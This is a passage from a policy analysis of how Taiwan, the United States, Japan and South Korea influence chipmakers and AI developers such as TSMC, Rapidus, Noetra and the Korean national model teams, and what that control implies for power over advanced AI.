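TSMC needs the economy ministry's approval for large overseas investments. Before a 2025 reform, this applied to any investment above NT$1.5 billion, or about $47 million (Taipei Times, 2025). An advanced chip factory costs hundreds of times more. The reform extends prior approval to smaller investments in certain countries and industries, and puts the grounds for refusal into a statute.

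Article 22 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Industrial Innovation Statute* (2025) lets the ministry refuse an investment, approve part of it or attach conditions. It can do so on four grounds: harm to national security, harm to the economy, a breach of treaty obligations, or a serious unresolved labour dispute at the company. If a problem appears later, the ministry can order the company to correct it and, in serious cases, to withdraw the investment.

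The legislature passed the reform in April 2025, and most of it took effect on 7 May, but the cabinet was left to choose a starting date for Article 22. Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*, a legal guide, still described that date as undecided. UDN's *產創條例第22條已三讀 台積赴美適用新法 落實N-1* reports that companies ignoring an order to correct or withdraw an investment can be fined up to NT$10 million (about $310,000) each time. TSMC could easily pay that, so the ministry's power depends on the company's unwillingness to defy a formal order at home.

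The ministry has used the approval process often, and it approved TSMC's investment in every case reported in 2026. TSMC accounted for $50 billion of the $61.25 billion of overseas investment that the ministry approved in the first seven months of the year, according to UDN's *經濟部：我國前七月對外投資612.5億美元、年增208.43%*. Of this, $20 billion was for Arizona and $30 billion was for a subsidiary that manages currency risk. On 4 December the ministry approved a ¥282 billion joint venture with Sony in Japan (UDN's *台積電砸2,820億日圓與Sony合資設公司 經濟部准了*).

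These approvals could mean that the ministry approves whatever TSMC requests, or that TSMC requests only what it knows the ministry will approve. A case from March slightly favours the second reading. UDN reports that TSMC had to apply again to upgrade its second factory in Kumamoto, Japan, to a 3-nanometre process. The ministry therefore has a say in what TSMC makes abroad as well as where.

The lawyer Julie Szu-Yi Lee worries about how much discretion this gives officials, and warns in *Corporate Double Exposure* (2025) that companies in strategic industries could become "de facto proxies for state strategy". "Harm to the economy" is a broad ground for refusal, and it could cover almost any large factory that a company builds in Arizona instead of Tainan. But the ministry announces its decisions, so it would struggle to hide a refusal the way Park's officials hid their orders to the Korean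 pension fund. Unpublished conditions, or a phone call before TSMC applies, would be harder to detect.

### The N-2 rule

Officials say they will keep TSMC's best technology in Taiwan. In 2025 Premier Cho Jung-tai promised an "N-1" rule, under which the American plants would stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. Officials later spoke of "N-2", or two generations. Neither phrase appears in Article 22, which leaves the list of restricted technologies to ministry regulations. UDN's report on the reform noted that no existing rule spelled out N-1 for chip investments in general, and that officials planned to rely on the new grounds for refusal.

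It matters a great deal how officials count. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC's second Arizona factory will start mass production in the third quarter of 2027 with the 2-nanometre process. TSMC had earlier planned 3-nanometre chips for that factory. In Taiwan, 2-nanometre chips are already in mass production, and TSMC plans to start trial production of the next full generation, A14, in 2027. The gap could then be anything from zero to two generations:

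| Taiwan's "newest" technology in late 2027 | Gap if Arizona makes 3-nanometre chips | Gap if Arizona makes 2-nanometre chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-nanometre, in mass production | One generation | None |
| A14, in trial production | Two generations | One generation |

Counting A16, a process between 2-nanometre and A14, as a generation would widen the gap. A minister can probably find a way of counting that allows or blocks a plant under N-2, so the rule is more useful as a bargaining position than as a legal limit. The cabinet's promise to work to keep the most advanced technology in Taiwan came only after TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona in July 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026)).

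Taiwan's National Security Act also makes it a crime to steal listed "core key technologies" for foreign powers. A partial list on the industry forum SemiWiki includes advanced packaging and the design of high-performance AI chips. The law protects TSMC from spies as much as it restricts the company.

### Land, water and electricity

TSMC needs large sites, water and a great deal of electricity to build in Taiwan, and it gets the electricity from a state-owned utility. The government's National Science and Technology Council runs the science parks where TSMC has its main factories. In July 2026 the council's head announced that TSMC would build three more packaging plants in one of these parks (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026)). UA.News' *Taiwan plans to create a park in Tainan for 1nm chips* describes another park, for which the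 council will arrange land, water and power. TSMC is the likely tenant but has not confirmed this.

Control of the power supply is, on paper, the government's strongest means of pressure on TSMC, but no president could cut the power without wrecking Taiwan's main industry and losing tax revenue and dividends. The government may well depend on TSMC more than TSMC depends on it. The innovation statute offers a 25 percent tax credit on advanced research to companies that hold "a key position in the international supply chain", a description that fits TSMC better than any other company. A government that plans industrial parks and tax rules around one company's next factory is at some risk of capture, even if the company never asks for anything improper.

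### Washington's terms

In August 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, considered taking shares in chipmakers in exchange for their subsidies. TrendForce's *U.S. Eyes TSMC Stake* (2025) lists the obstacles at TSMC. Congress would have had to change the law, TSMC's board would have had to agree, and the company would have had to file with Taiwan's investment regulator. Foreign investors, who own nearly 80 percent of TSMC, would probably have objected. TSMC's shares fell 4.22 percent after the first report, and within days an American official said the Commerce Department was not seeking equity in the company. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Wei says U.S. will not ask for stake in company* (2025) adds that TSMC denied ever having discussed the idea.

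Tariffs worked better. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed a trade deal that cut the general American tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion of credit. Lutnick wanted 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to America and threatened a tariff of about 100 percent on companies that did not build there, according to Hunnicutt's *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal*.

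The deal ties tariff relief to building factories in America. While a company is building one, it can import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity tariff-free. Once the factory is running, the limit falls to 1.5 times its output. Suppose TSMC can make 100 units worldwide. If it makes 10 of them in America, it can import 15 of the other 90 tariff-free. If it makes 40 there, it can import all 60 that it makes elsewhere. The quota therefore rewards TSMC for moving production to America until it makes 40% there, the share Lutnick wanted, but gives it no reason to move more.

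Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the $250 billion reflected what companies already planned to spend. TSMC attributes its expansion to American customers who want more chips. Both explanations are probably partly true, but they are also convenient, because governments and companies don't like to admit giving in to threats. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) claimed the credit for Washington and put TSMC's total commitment at $265 billion, for 12 American facilities.

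The United States kept pressing Taiwan after the deal. In June, Taiwan was still trying to settle its companies' quotas before Washington set its chip tariff, which Cheng hoped would come as late as possible (CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)). In July, the United States put a separate 10 percent duty on some Taiwanese goods, and Cheng said the rate was not final (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)). By September, Lutnick expected another $20 billion to $30 billion of Taiwanese investment (Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026)).

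### Whose orders could TSMC refuse?

TSMC can refuse customers, even rich and well-connected ones. In October 2026 Elon Musk suggested that TSMC might rent part of Terafab, his planned chip complex in Texas, but would not run production there. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, replied that "the fab has got to be run by TSMC", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*. Buyers have so few other sources of advanced chips that TSMC can risk losing a deal with one of them.

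TSMC complied with a new American rule in November. The rule took effect on the 19th and requires foundries to presume that chips made with 16-nanometre or finer processes for affected Chinese designers need an export licence. TSMC could previously check the designs itself and clear the less powerful ones. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it had halted orders that lacked a licence, and TSMC said the next day that it would comply. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, the Reuters report as carried by the Straits Times, says that some Chinese designers of AI chips had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until then. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* reports that the rule also delayed orders from designers outside China.

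Washington can do this because TSMC relies on American equipment, software and customers. Taiwan's own controls are weaker. In October 2026 its government was planning to add AI servers and advanced chips to its export control list, but gave no date. The change would make unlicensed shipments to China a crime. A month later the legislature held a hearing on a bill to restrict chip exports to China. TSMC sent three people, who said nothing, according to UDN. Several lawyers there asked for clear rules, and protection for exporters whose customers deceive them.

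Taipei could still stop TSMC from building a particular plant abroad, and TSMC would probably obey while challenging the decision in court. The hardest case would be a direct conflict between the two governments, for instance if Washington made tariff relief depend on A14 production in Arizona and Taipei refused to allow it. TSMC could not satisfy both, but it might welcome the refusal, because a legal ban would be a better excuse in Washington than its own reluctance. Taiwan's government might give way first, though, because it needs American weapons and support.

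On the five tests, Taiwan's government has few of the votes in TSMC and does not seem to pick its managers. Its formal power over the company is substantial, but using it would have serious drawbacks. TSMC can refuse its customers most easily, Taiwan's government less easily, and the American government least easily when it issues an export rule. This arrangement is nearly the reverse of the one at Rapidus, Japan's new chipmaker, where the state has taken a large ownership role.

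### What control of a foundry gives over AGI

TSMC prints its customers' chip designs on silicon wafers. The finished chips go into servers that a cloud company or AI developer installs in a data centre, where the developer trains its model. TSMC never receives the model and cannot give it instructions. A ruler who controlled TSMC completely could therefore decide who gets new chips, but would not have an AGI.

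Denying a developer chips works best before it has enough of them. Suppose a developer has a million AI chips and wants another million to train a more capable model. If the foundry cuts it off, the developer has to wait, find a worse supplier or make better use of the chips it has. But it can still run any model it has already trained on those chips, so the cut-off would come too late to stop it from using a finished AGI. The cut-off would also take time to have an effect, because chips already made would keep reaching buyers.

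Refusing to supply chips is also hard to aim at one developer. TSMC sells AI chips mostly to designers like Nvidia, which sell them to many developers, so refusing Nvidia would hurt all of them. Refusing a single developer requires knowing where chips end up, and TSMC does not always know. In 2024 it suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip TSMC had made turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which American sanctions bar from buying such technology. TSMC's new checks on customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes should help, but they require a lot of investigation.

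A foundry could in theory alter a chip's design to add a hidden weakness. This might let someone disable the chip or steal data from it, but it would be a poor way to direct a model, and discovery would ruin the company. Chip designers are better placed to build in remote locks or location checks, and they would then control those features.

Control over chip supply is therefore mostly a power to delay. That could still be valuable if a developer or a foreign leader were close to AGI and clearly meant to misuse it, because a year's delay might give courts or other governments time to act. But Taiwan has based its diplomacy on not threatening its customers. In September 2026 President Lai Ching-te told an industry fair that Taiwan had "kept its promises" to supply the world, and he credited democracy and the rule of law (The Straits Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess is built on democracy and rule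 of law* (2026)). The November rule suggests that Washington is much more willing to restrict supply.

### Taiwan's own model

Taiwan's public effort to build AI models is small by comparison. Its best-known product is TAIDE, a family of language models that the National Science and Technology Council has developed since 2023 for Taiwanese users. The council's researchers built the early versions by further training the American company Meta's Llama models on text in traditional Chinese characters. The state runs the project itself, so ministers need not go through a private company to control the model, but TAIDE is far too weak for this to give them control of AGI. A Taiwanese president who wanted an obedient AGI would have to get it from a foreign developer, and TSMC, the company he has most power over, could offer that developer only chips.

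## Japan's Rapidus and Noetra, 2021 to 2026

Taiwan makes advanced chips but would have to get a powerful AI model from abroad. Japan's government is paying private companies to develop both at home. Rapidus, a start-up in Hokkaido, is trying to make chips nearly as advanced as TSMC's. The government has bought more than half of its shares but normally has only 11.5 percent of the votes. It can convert its non-voting shares into voting shares if the industry minister judges that the company is in serious trouble. Noetra, a newer company, is developing an AI model for robots. It will receive ¥387.3 billion of public money this fiscal year, apparently without giving the state any shares.

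### Why Tokyo went back to industrial policy

Japan once had about half of the world's chip market and now has less than 10 percent. In slides from April 2026, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which replaced MITI in 2001, blames the decline on trade disputes with the United States, an insistence on all-Japanese technology and slow digitalisation, among other things.

In June 2021, while a chip shortage was disrupting car plants, METI published a new strategy for the chip industry. The government then subsidised TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, and in 2022 it designated chips a critical material on economic security grounds (Argus Media, *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project*, 2026). Also in 2022, eight large companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus with ¥7.3 billion. Rapidus is developing 2-nanometre chips with IBM and plans to start mass production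 between October 2027 and March 2028.

In the 1960s MITI could withhold foreign currency or coal from a company that resisted it. Its successor, METI, has no comparable hold over industry, so it offers companies money instead. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* caps state research funding for Rapidus at ¥1.72 trillion up to March 2026 and another ¥631.5 billion for the following year. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants more spending of this kind, which she calls "crisis management investment", and has told her ministers to plan multi-year budgets and government purchases for 17 strategic industries. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan's government and private investors* reports that METI's budget for advanced chips and AI was set to almost quadruple, to about ¥1.23 trillion.

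The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, called Rapidus "a national endeavor that cannot afford to fail", in the translation of METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). This is a strange thing for a developmental state to announce, because state steering of industry worked, to the extent that it did, because officials were willing to drop firms that missed their targets. Akazawa will now find it hard to drop Rapidus, and its managers know that.

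Executives from Rapidus and its shareholders also help to make the policy. Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, sits on the working group drafting the government's investment plan for AI and chips. So do the chairman of Sony and the president of Fujitsu, which both own shares in Rapidus. Officials need to hear from chipmakers, who also have a good reason to recommend more spending on chips.

### How a public agency became a shareholder

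Research contracts gave the government no votes in Rapidus. The Diet therefore amended a law on information processing in April 2025, with Rapidus in mind, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Government to Demand "Golden Share" in Semiconductor Firm Rapidus*. The amendment lets the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under METI, buy shares in a chipmaker that the minister selects. The agency can also guarantee the chipmaker's debts and give it equipment in exchange for shares.

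METI invited applications from 3 September to 2 October 2025 and selected Rapidus on 21 November. The Industrial Structure Council, which advises the minister, assessed only Rapidus in its report on the selection. The company must now report regularly to the minister and get his approval to change its business plan.

IPA's operating standards, *情報処理の促進に関する法律第47条第１項第13号及び第15号に係る出資等業務基準* (2025), require it to get the minister's consent every time it invests in Rapidus, votes its shares or sells them. Under the standards, IPA should by default respect the management's judgement. The Japanese minister can openly decide how IPA votes, whereas Korean officials had to hide their minister's role in the pension fund's vote on Samsung. This openness makes it easier for the Japanese minister to direct the votes, but harder to deny having done so.

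### What ¥250 billion buys

The government invested ¥100 billion in Rapidus in February 2026, alongside ¥167.6 billion from 32 companies. It invested another ¥150 billion in June, which brought Rapidus's capital to ¥424.95 billion, according to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026).

In normal times the state may have only one percentage point more of the votes than the largest private shareholder. Its 11.5 percent therefore implies that the largest private shareholder has about 10.5 percent. The private investors and founders paid ¥174.95 billion in total. If *x* is the value of the state's voting shares in billions of yen, and every yen bought the same number of shares, then:

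x / (x + 174.95) = 0.115, so x ≈ 22.7

This fits a Nikkei report, cited in The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus*, that the state's voting shares are worth just over ¥20 billion. Its other shares, worth about ¥227 billion, carry no votes until the state converts them. The table shows what full conversion would have given the state after each investment.

| | After February 2026 | After June 2026 |
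| --- | --- | --- |
| State's investment (¥ billion) | 100 | 250 |
| Total capital (¥ billion) | 274.95 | 424.95 |
| State's votes in normal times | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| State's votes after full conversion | 36.4% | 58.8% |

Newspapers round the last row up to 40 and 60 percent, which hides how much the June investment changed. With 36.4 percent, the state could have blocked a merger, which needs two-thirds of the votes, but it could not have chosen the board alone. With 58.8 percent, it could appoint and dismiss every director, which normally takes a simple majority. On these figures, the state could not take majority control until June, although Japan Today's *Japanese gov't owns 11% voting rights in Rapidus* reported in February that it could convert its shares to "seize majority control".

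Rapidus's finance chief told reporters that conversion would raise the state's votes to two-thirds or more, the level the Industrial Structure Council wanted. The state would first need about ¥100 billion more in shares, which would bring its investment to ¥350 billion of ¥524.95 billion, or 66.7 percent. It may not have to pay for these shares in cash, since Jiji Press reports that the government is considering giving Rapidus state-owned assets at the production site in return for shares.

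Private investment would reduce the share of votes the state could gain through conversion. Rapidus is seeking about ¥1 trillion of private equity. If it raises that much in total and the state stops at ¥250 billion, conversion would give the state only 20 percent of the votes. The emergency power is therefore strongest if private investors don't invest, which is also when Rapidus is most likely to need rescuing.

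The private shareholders normally have 88.5 percent of the votes but have supplied only about 6 percent of the money, counting the state's research contracts at their maximum value. Rapidus needs more than ¥7 trillion in total, and Japan's three largest banks are considering lending it up to ¥2 trillion if the government guarantees the loans. Sanko Steamship could turn down state loans because it had other lenders, but Rapidus has few lenders who would act without consulting METI. Despite its small share of the votes, the state therefore has about as much power over Rapidus as it had over the invented Seorak AI with 4 percent of the shares.

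### What the golden share blocks

The government also holds a golden share in Rapidus, which lets it veto 13 kinds of decision, according to METI's published share terms. These include dissolving the company, issuing new shares, merging, buying into other companies, and selling or licensing core technology in a way that would seriously affect the business.

The veto also covers the appointment and dismissal of directors, but only while a single private shareholder, or a group acting together, has at least 5 percent of the votes. The largest private shareholder has about 10.5 percent, so the state can already reject a director. It cannot use the veto to appoint one, but a board that expects a veto will probably ask the ministry about a candidate before nominating them.

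Rapidus's finance chief described the golden share as a tool for economic security problems, and Takaichi gave the same purpose when she announced the investment. METI's criteria, in force since 17 February 2026, are wider. The minister may consent to vetoing a decision that would raise security concerns or make the government's chip policy harder to achieve. The second ground could cover a sensible commercial decision, such as making fewer 2-nanometre chips because customers want something cheaper.

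The Japanese government has also held a golden share in Inpex, an oil and gas company, for about two decades and does not appear to have used its veto. The American government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary told its chief executive that the government would use its rights. Counting formal vetoes would therefore understate the influence of a golden share, since a government may only need to tell a company that it would use its rights.

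### Who decides that Rapidus is in trouble

The minister does, after IPA asks for his consent. According to METI's slides, he should agree to conversion only if he judges that both of these conditions are met:

1. There is a serious problem of one of three kinds. The company is likely to become insolvent in the short or medium term even after trying to improve its management; a leading executive is unable to work for a long period; or false accounts, a legal violation, a serious breach of contract or a false report to the government has come to light.
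2. The government has consulted the company and still sees no prospect of concrete improvement.

The Industrial Structure Council also said the government should consult the private investors in good faith before acting. The investors can object, but the published terms give them no veto.

An outsider can easily check some of these conditions, such as whether an executive has been in hospital for six months. But judging whether a start-up is "likely" to become insolvent requires a forecast, and almost any chipmaker that has yet to sell many chips could look insolvent without its next subsidy. The ministry also did not limit "legal violation" to serious offences, so a minister could invoke a minor one selectively, as Korean governments could with chaebol owners.

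Under the terms, the government can also decide the policy if shareholders are deadlocked for a long time over directors, new shares or the changes needed for a stock market listing, which Rapidus plans for around fiscal 2031. It must first consult the company and the other shareholders, but it can use this power even when there is no financial crisis. Press reports mostly describe the terms for normal times and emergencies.

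It is much less clear whether a court could review the minister's judgement. IPA's operating standards, METI's criteria and the council's report do not mention courts. Suing the ministry would probably be difficult, because Japanese courts generally review only official acts that directly change someone's legal rights. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to review a minister's approval of a public corporation's plans for a railway to Narita Airport, because it considered the approval an internal act of government. The minister's consent to a request from IPA looks rather similar.

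A private shareholder might do better to sue under ordinary company law, arguing that the conditions for conversion had not been met or that a later shareholder vote was invalid. But judges may hesitate to overrule a ministry's forecast about a company it has monitored for years. Rapidus itself would be unlikely to sue the people who pay for its research.

### Private in normal times, public in a crisis

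The council's reasons for keeping the state's votes low included reassuring customers and allowing quick decisions. Rapidus says it is negotiating with more than 60 companies, most of them foreign, and an American chip designer may not want to send its plans to a factory run by the Japanese government. A private majority also makes it harder for a politician to demand a factory in his constituency.

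If the company fails, though, taxpayers have the most to lose, so it seems fair that their government can replace the managers. Ordinary lenders and venture investors often negotiate similar rights. METI also published its conditions in advance. Unlike President Chun, who could dissolve Kukje in secret, a Japanese minister who took over Rapidus without a good reason would have to explain the decision to 32 investors, including Toyota, Sony and the country's largest banks.

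However, the same minister can help cause the crisis and then decide that it has occurred. Suppose he delays a research payment and the government withholds its guarantee on a bank loan. Rapidus would soon run short of cash and look unlikely to pay its debts, which would meet the first condition for conversion. Korea's finance ministry treated the Kukje group in a similar way in 1984. Such a plot is unlikely at Rapidus, since it would wreck a project on which the government has staked its reputation, but the possibility alone could make managers more obedient.

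Outsiders would also find it hard to check what the government is doing in a crisis. The Diet votes on funding for Rapidus every year, but the published terms do not require a Diet vote on conversion or set a date for the government to give the votes back. The government is supposed to brief an expert subcommittee at least every three months. METI's public report for April 2026, *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026), states that the company's accounts and cash flow are in line with the plan but does not give the figures. Some secrecy is reasonable because TSMC would want to see them, but it leaves the public unable to check the ministry's claim.

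Takeo Doi, a professor at Keio University, told Nikkei that joint public and private investment often produces irresponsible governance, and that Rapidus should be clear about which side leads. Managers could take too many risks because they expect a rescue, and officials could blame the managers for any failure. Minoru Shimamoto of Hitotsubashi University doubts that the government could control every aspect of the company even if it took the lead.

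Doi's worry seems more pressing than a sudden takeover. The minister can already influence Rapidus through its next payment and his power to approve changes to its plan, so he has little need to convert any shares. The voting limits still help the company refuse small requests and reassure its customers, but they would help much less with a request the minister cared strongly about.

### Noetra

A large part of Japan's money for AI models goes to Noetra, which was founded by SoftBank, Sony, NEC, Honda and other companies. Those four also own shares in Rapidus (Rapidus, 2026). Noetra's model is for "physical AI", meaning AI that perceives its surroundings and controls machines such as robots. METI thinks Japan has a better chance in physical AI than in chatbots because Japanese factories have decades of production data and experience with machinery.

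Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reports that METI awarded the project ¥387.3 billion on 30 June 2026. Engineers from SoftBank and the start-up Preferred Networks will work on it with the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute under METI. They plan to release a first model as early as the fiscal year ending in March 2027, and an improved one each year after, using data from manufacturers. METI wants Japanese companies in general to be able to use the model.

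The project could receive up to ¥1 trillion over five years, with later payments tied to progress, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026). More than 60 percent of that potential funding still depends on how officials judge Noetra's work. This is the old developmental bargain of state support in exchange for results, but improvement in an AI model is harder to verify than an export order, and the officials judging Noetra's model will come from the same government that chose the company.

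Jiji describes the ¥387.3 billion as aid and mentions no state shares, votes, veto or rights over manufacturers' data. It also names no rival applicants, so it is unclear how much competition Noetra faced. If these accounts are complete, METI has less formal control over Noetra than over Rapidus, even though it has given Noetra more in one year than the ¥250 billion it has invested in Rapidus's shares.

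The ministry would still have ways to influence the project. Its own institute is helping to build the model, so officials should know a good deal about how it works. The contract may also give the state rights that a shareholder would not automatically have. Under Japan's usual rules for commissioned research, a company can keep its patents and software if it lets the government use them free of charge when the public interest requires it. If Noetra's award is a research commission on those terms, the state might be able to demand a copy of the model without owning any shares. A grant or subsidy could have quite different terms, so METI should publish the agreement.

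Japanese officials fear that foreign AI companies will absorb the know-how in manufacturers' factory records. According to HeadTopics' *経産省、国産AI開発へ5年で1兆円超支援へ 海外依存脱却狙う*, an aggregator's summary of a Japanese news story, ten companies in a METI support programme built on existing AI models, four of them on Chinese ones. A domestic model avoids sending the data abroad, but a manufacturer might be just as unhappy if Noetra's founders learned its methods. Honda's competitors, for instance, would want to know who can see their records before handing any over.

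Japan's plans for robots make ownership of Noetra's model more important than its first version will suggest. The government wants 10 million AI robots in use by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). If many of them ran on Noetra's model, whoever approved its updates could change how all of those robots behave. Even if the model fell far short of AGI, that person or group would have a great deal of power.

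### LINE Yahoo and the reach of a request

METI could also just ask Noetra for what it wants. A dispute in 2024 shows how far such a request can go, though it involved another ministry. LY Corporation runs Yahoo Japan and LINE, a messaging app with more than 90 million users in Japan. SoftBank and the Korean internet company Naver each owned half of a holding company that owned about 64 percent of LY.

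In late 2023 LY disclosed that attackers had reached its systems through Naver's cloud business and stolen several hundred thousand personal records. In March 2024 the communications ministry issued written administrative guidance asking LY to improve its security, rely less on Naver and, more surprisingly, review its capital relationship with Naver. In April the ministry said LY's plans were inadequate and asked it again to speed up.

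LY could legally have declined the guidance, but it asked its parent companies, Naver and SoftBank, to reconsider its ownership. Naver's chief executive called such guidance very unusual. SoftBank stood to gain sole control if it bought Naver's share.

Many Koreans saw the guidance as an attempt to take a successful Korean business. South Korea's government expressed regret and said it would respond firmly to any unfair treatment. Lee Jae Myung, then the opposition leader and now president, compared the affair to Japan's seizure of Korean territory. Yoon Suk Yeol, the president at the time, raised it with Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in May. Kishida replied that the ministry had asked for a security review and was not ordering Naver to sell. In July LY told the ministry that its owners found a short-term change difficult, and the ministry did not insist. Naver kept its half of the holding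 company, while LY promised to separate its systems from Naver's and stop outsourcing work to it.

The ministry had a good reason to act, since Naver was both a supplier that LY needed to supervise and one of the owners supervising LY. Even so, a non-binding request was enough to make LY ask Naver, a major shareholder, to consider selling. The request did not change LY's ownership because the South Korean government supported Naver, as Washington supports Coupang in Korea. The ministry had also put its request in writing, so Naver and Seoul knew what to object to. A purely Japanese shareholder that received the same request by telephone would have neither advantage.

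### SoftBank on both sides

SoftBank Corp., a telephone company, is one of Noetra's founders and a shareholder in Rapidus. Its parent, SoftBank Group, had invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI, a foreign competitor of Noetra, by the end of 2025 and owned about 11 percent of the company. That investment is roughly five times the public money that Noetra can expect over five years. The two SoftBank companies also have a joint venture with OpenAI that sells OpenAI's systems to Japanese businesses.

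HeadTopics traces the national project partly to Junichi Miyakawa, SoftBank Corp.'s president, who was shocked by how good OpenAI's o3 model was. Days later he raised the matter at a METI meeting, which helped bring the Japanese companies together. As with Korea's sovereign AI campaign, the government did not simply choose a goal and steer companies toward it.

A national champion is supposed to do well when its country's industry does well. SoftBank can profit if Noetra succeeds, but also if Noetra fails and Japanese companies buy from OpenAI. It won't necessarily hold Noetra back, because SoftBank Corp. has its own shareholders, the other founders would notice if it sent its weakest engineers, and a model that controls robots need not compete directly with ChatGPT. SoftBank probably also knows more than METI about what a leading model requires.

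The conflict may be sharper in robotics. In October 2025 SoftBank Group agreed to buy the robot business of the Swiss company ABB. Japan's other robot makers would then be giving their data to a project co-founded by a competitor's affiliate. They might reasonably withhold their best data, which would weaken the model.

SoftBank's foreign investments also make the company harder for METI to direct. Rapidus would have little money if the ministry withdrew, but SoftBank would survive losing Noetra's grant. The other founders are also large companies with their own businesses. Noetra may be less secure, because its founders could refuse to replace the public money if it stopped. METI might therefore be able to direct Noetra but not its owners. If Noetra's model turned out badly, SoftBank could still sell OpenAI's, while the ministry would have spent up to ¥1 trillion and would still need a foreign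 supplier.

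## Korea's national AI projects, 2025 and 2026

South Korea started with five AI teams competing for public chips and data, whereas Japan's industry ministry is backing one main developer, Noetra. The Korean government planned to eliminate three teams and support the last two as national champions, but in 2026 it concluded that even the winners would be too weak. It now plans to buy about ₩4.7 trillion ($3.5 billion) of shares in a much larger project, which would make the state part-owner of a leading AI developer. In late October the science ministry had still not decided how big the state's stake would be or whether to create a new company.

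### Five teams and a moving target

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched a competition in June 2025 to develop Korean foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Fifteen teams applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. KBS World's *IA : cinq consortiums retenus pour développer un modèle de base sud-coréen* reports that the ministry looked for teams that could design a model and carry out its initial training themselves, and that would commit to releasing it openly so that companies and universities could build on it. The open release limits what a president could do with the models, since no one can keep exclusive control of them once the public can download them.

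The first year's support was worth ₩200 billion, including chips and training data, according to KBS World's *Pemerintah Korsel Dukung 5 Konsorsium untuk Kembangkan Model Dasar AI Lokal*. The ministry would evaluate the teams every six months, and the last two would earn the right to call their models "K-AI". The chips belong to the government, so a team that loses a round also loses access to them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports that the application guidelines let the government adjust or suspend support if the budget requires it.

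Park Chung-hee's officials made firms meet export targets. The AI teams had to aim for 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, a harder target to hit because it rises as those models improve. If the leading model scores 50 on a test, a Korean model needs 47.5, but that rises to 57 if the leading score reaches 60 while the Korean team is training its model.

In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had been building language models for years, but the ministry decided that its entry did not meet the independence requirement because it reused foreign components. This was a strict reading of sovereignty, since a foreign supplier can't take back a component that Naver has already downloaded. But the rule had some point, because Naver may struggle to improve a component it cannot rebuild or to check it for hidden weaknesses.

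The ministry then opened a place for one more team and let the eliminated teams apply again. Naver and NC said they would not. Kakao and KT, which had failed to make the first five, also stayed out, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't starts process to pick 1 more contender for AI foundation model* (2026). The place went to a start-up, Motif Technologies.

### Why Motif lost

In the second round, in August 2026, the ministry awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), 35 for expert reviews and 25 for user tests. It kept the teams' individual scores secret, but Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports the averages and the gaps:

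| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average of the four teams | Gap between best and worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Expert reviews | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User tests | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

The user tests carried the fewest points but separated the teams the most.

The ministry eliminated Motif. Its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent comparison of AI models, ranking tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. According to Seoul Shinmun's *국가대표 AI 경쟁 판 바뀐다… ‘프런티어 AI’ 프로젝트로 전환 검토* (2026), it beat the other three Korean teams on that index but finished last of the four overall. Even if Motif also led the ministry's own benchmarks by the full 4 points, which is not known, a rival that beat it by 5 points in the user tests would have overtaken it.

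Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said Motif had outstanding technology but scored somewhat lower on usability and applicability. The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, and SK Telecom's for its performance in mathematics and Korean and its large-scale commercial use. It also praised Upstage's links with the internet portal Daum and with FuriosaAI, a Korean AI chip designer.

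Large groups have an advantage on a test like this. SK Telecom can put its model in front of millions of phone customers, which Motif cannot do however good its engineers are. But Upstage is a start-up too, and Naver, Kakao, KT and NC all lost despite being much bigger than Motif. The scoring seems to have favoured teams that already had users or partners with users, and chaebol usually have both. The ministry can defend that, because a national model that nobody uses is a poor use of public money. Keeping the scores secret is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell whether Motif lost narrowly on a sensible test or whether someone wanted it eliminated.

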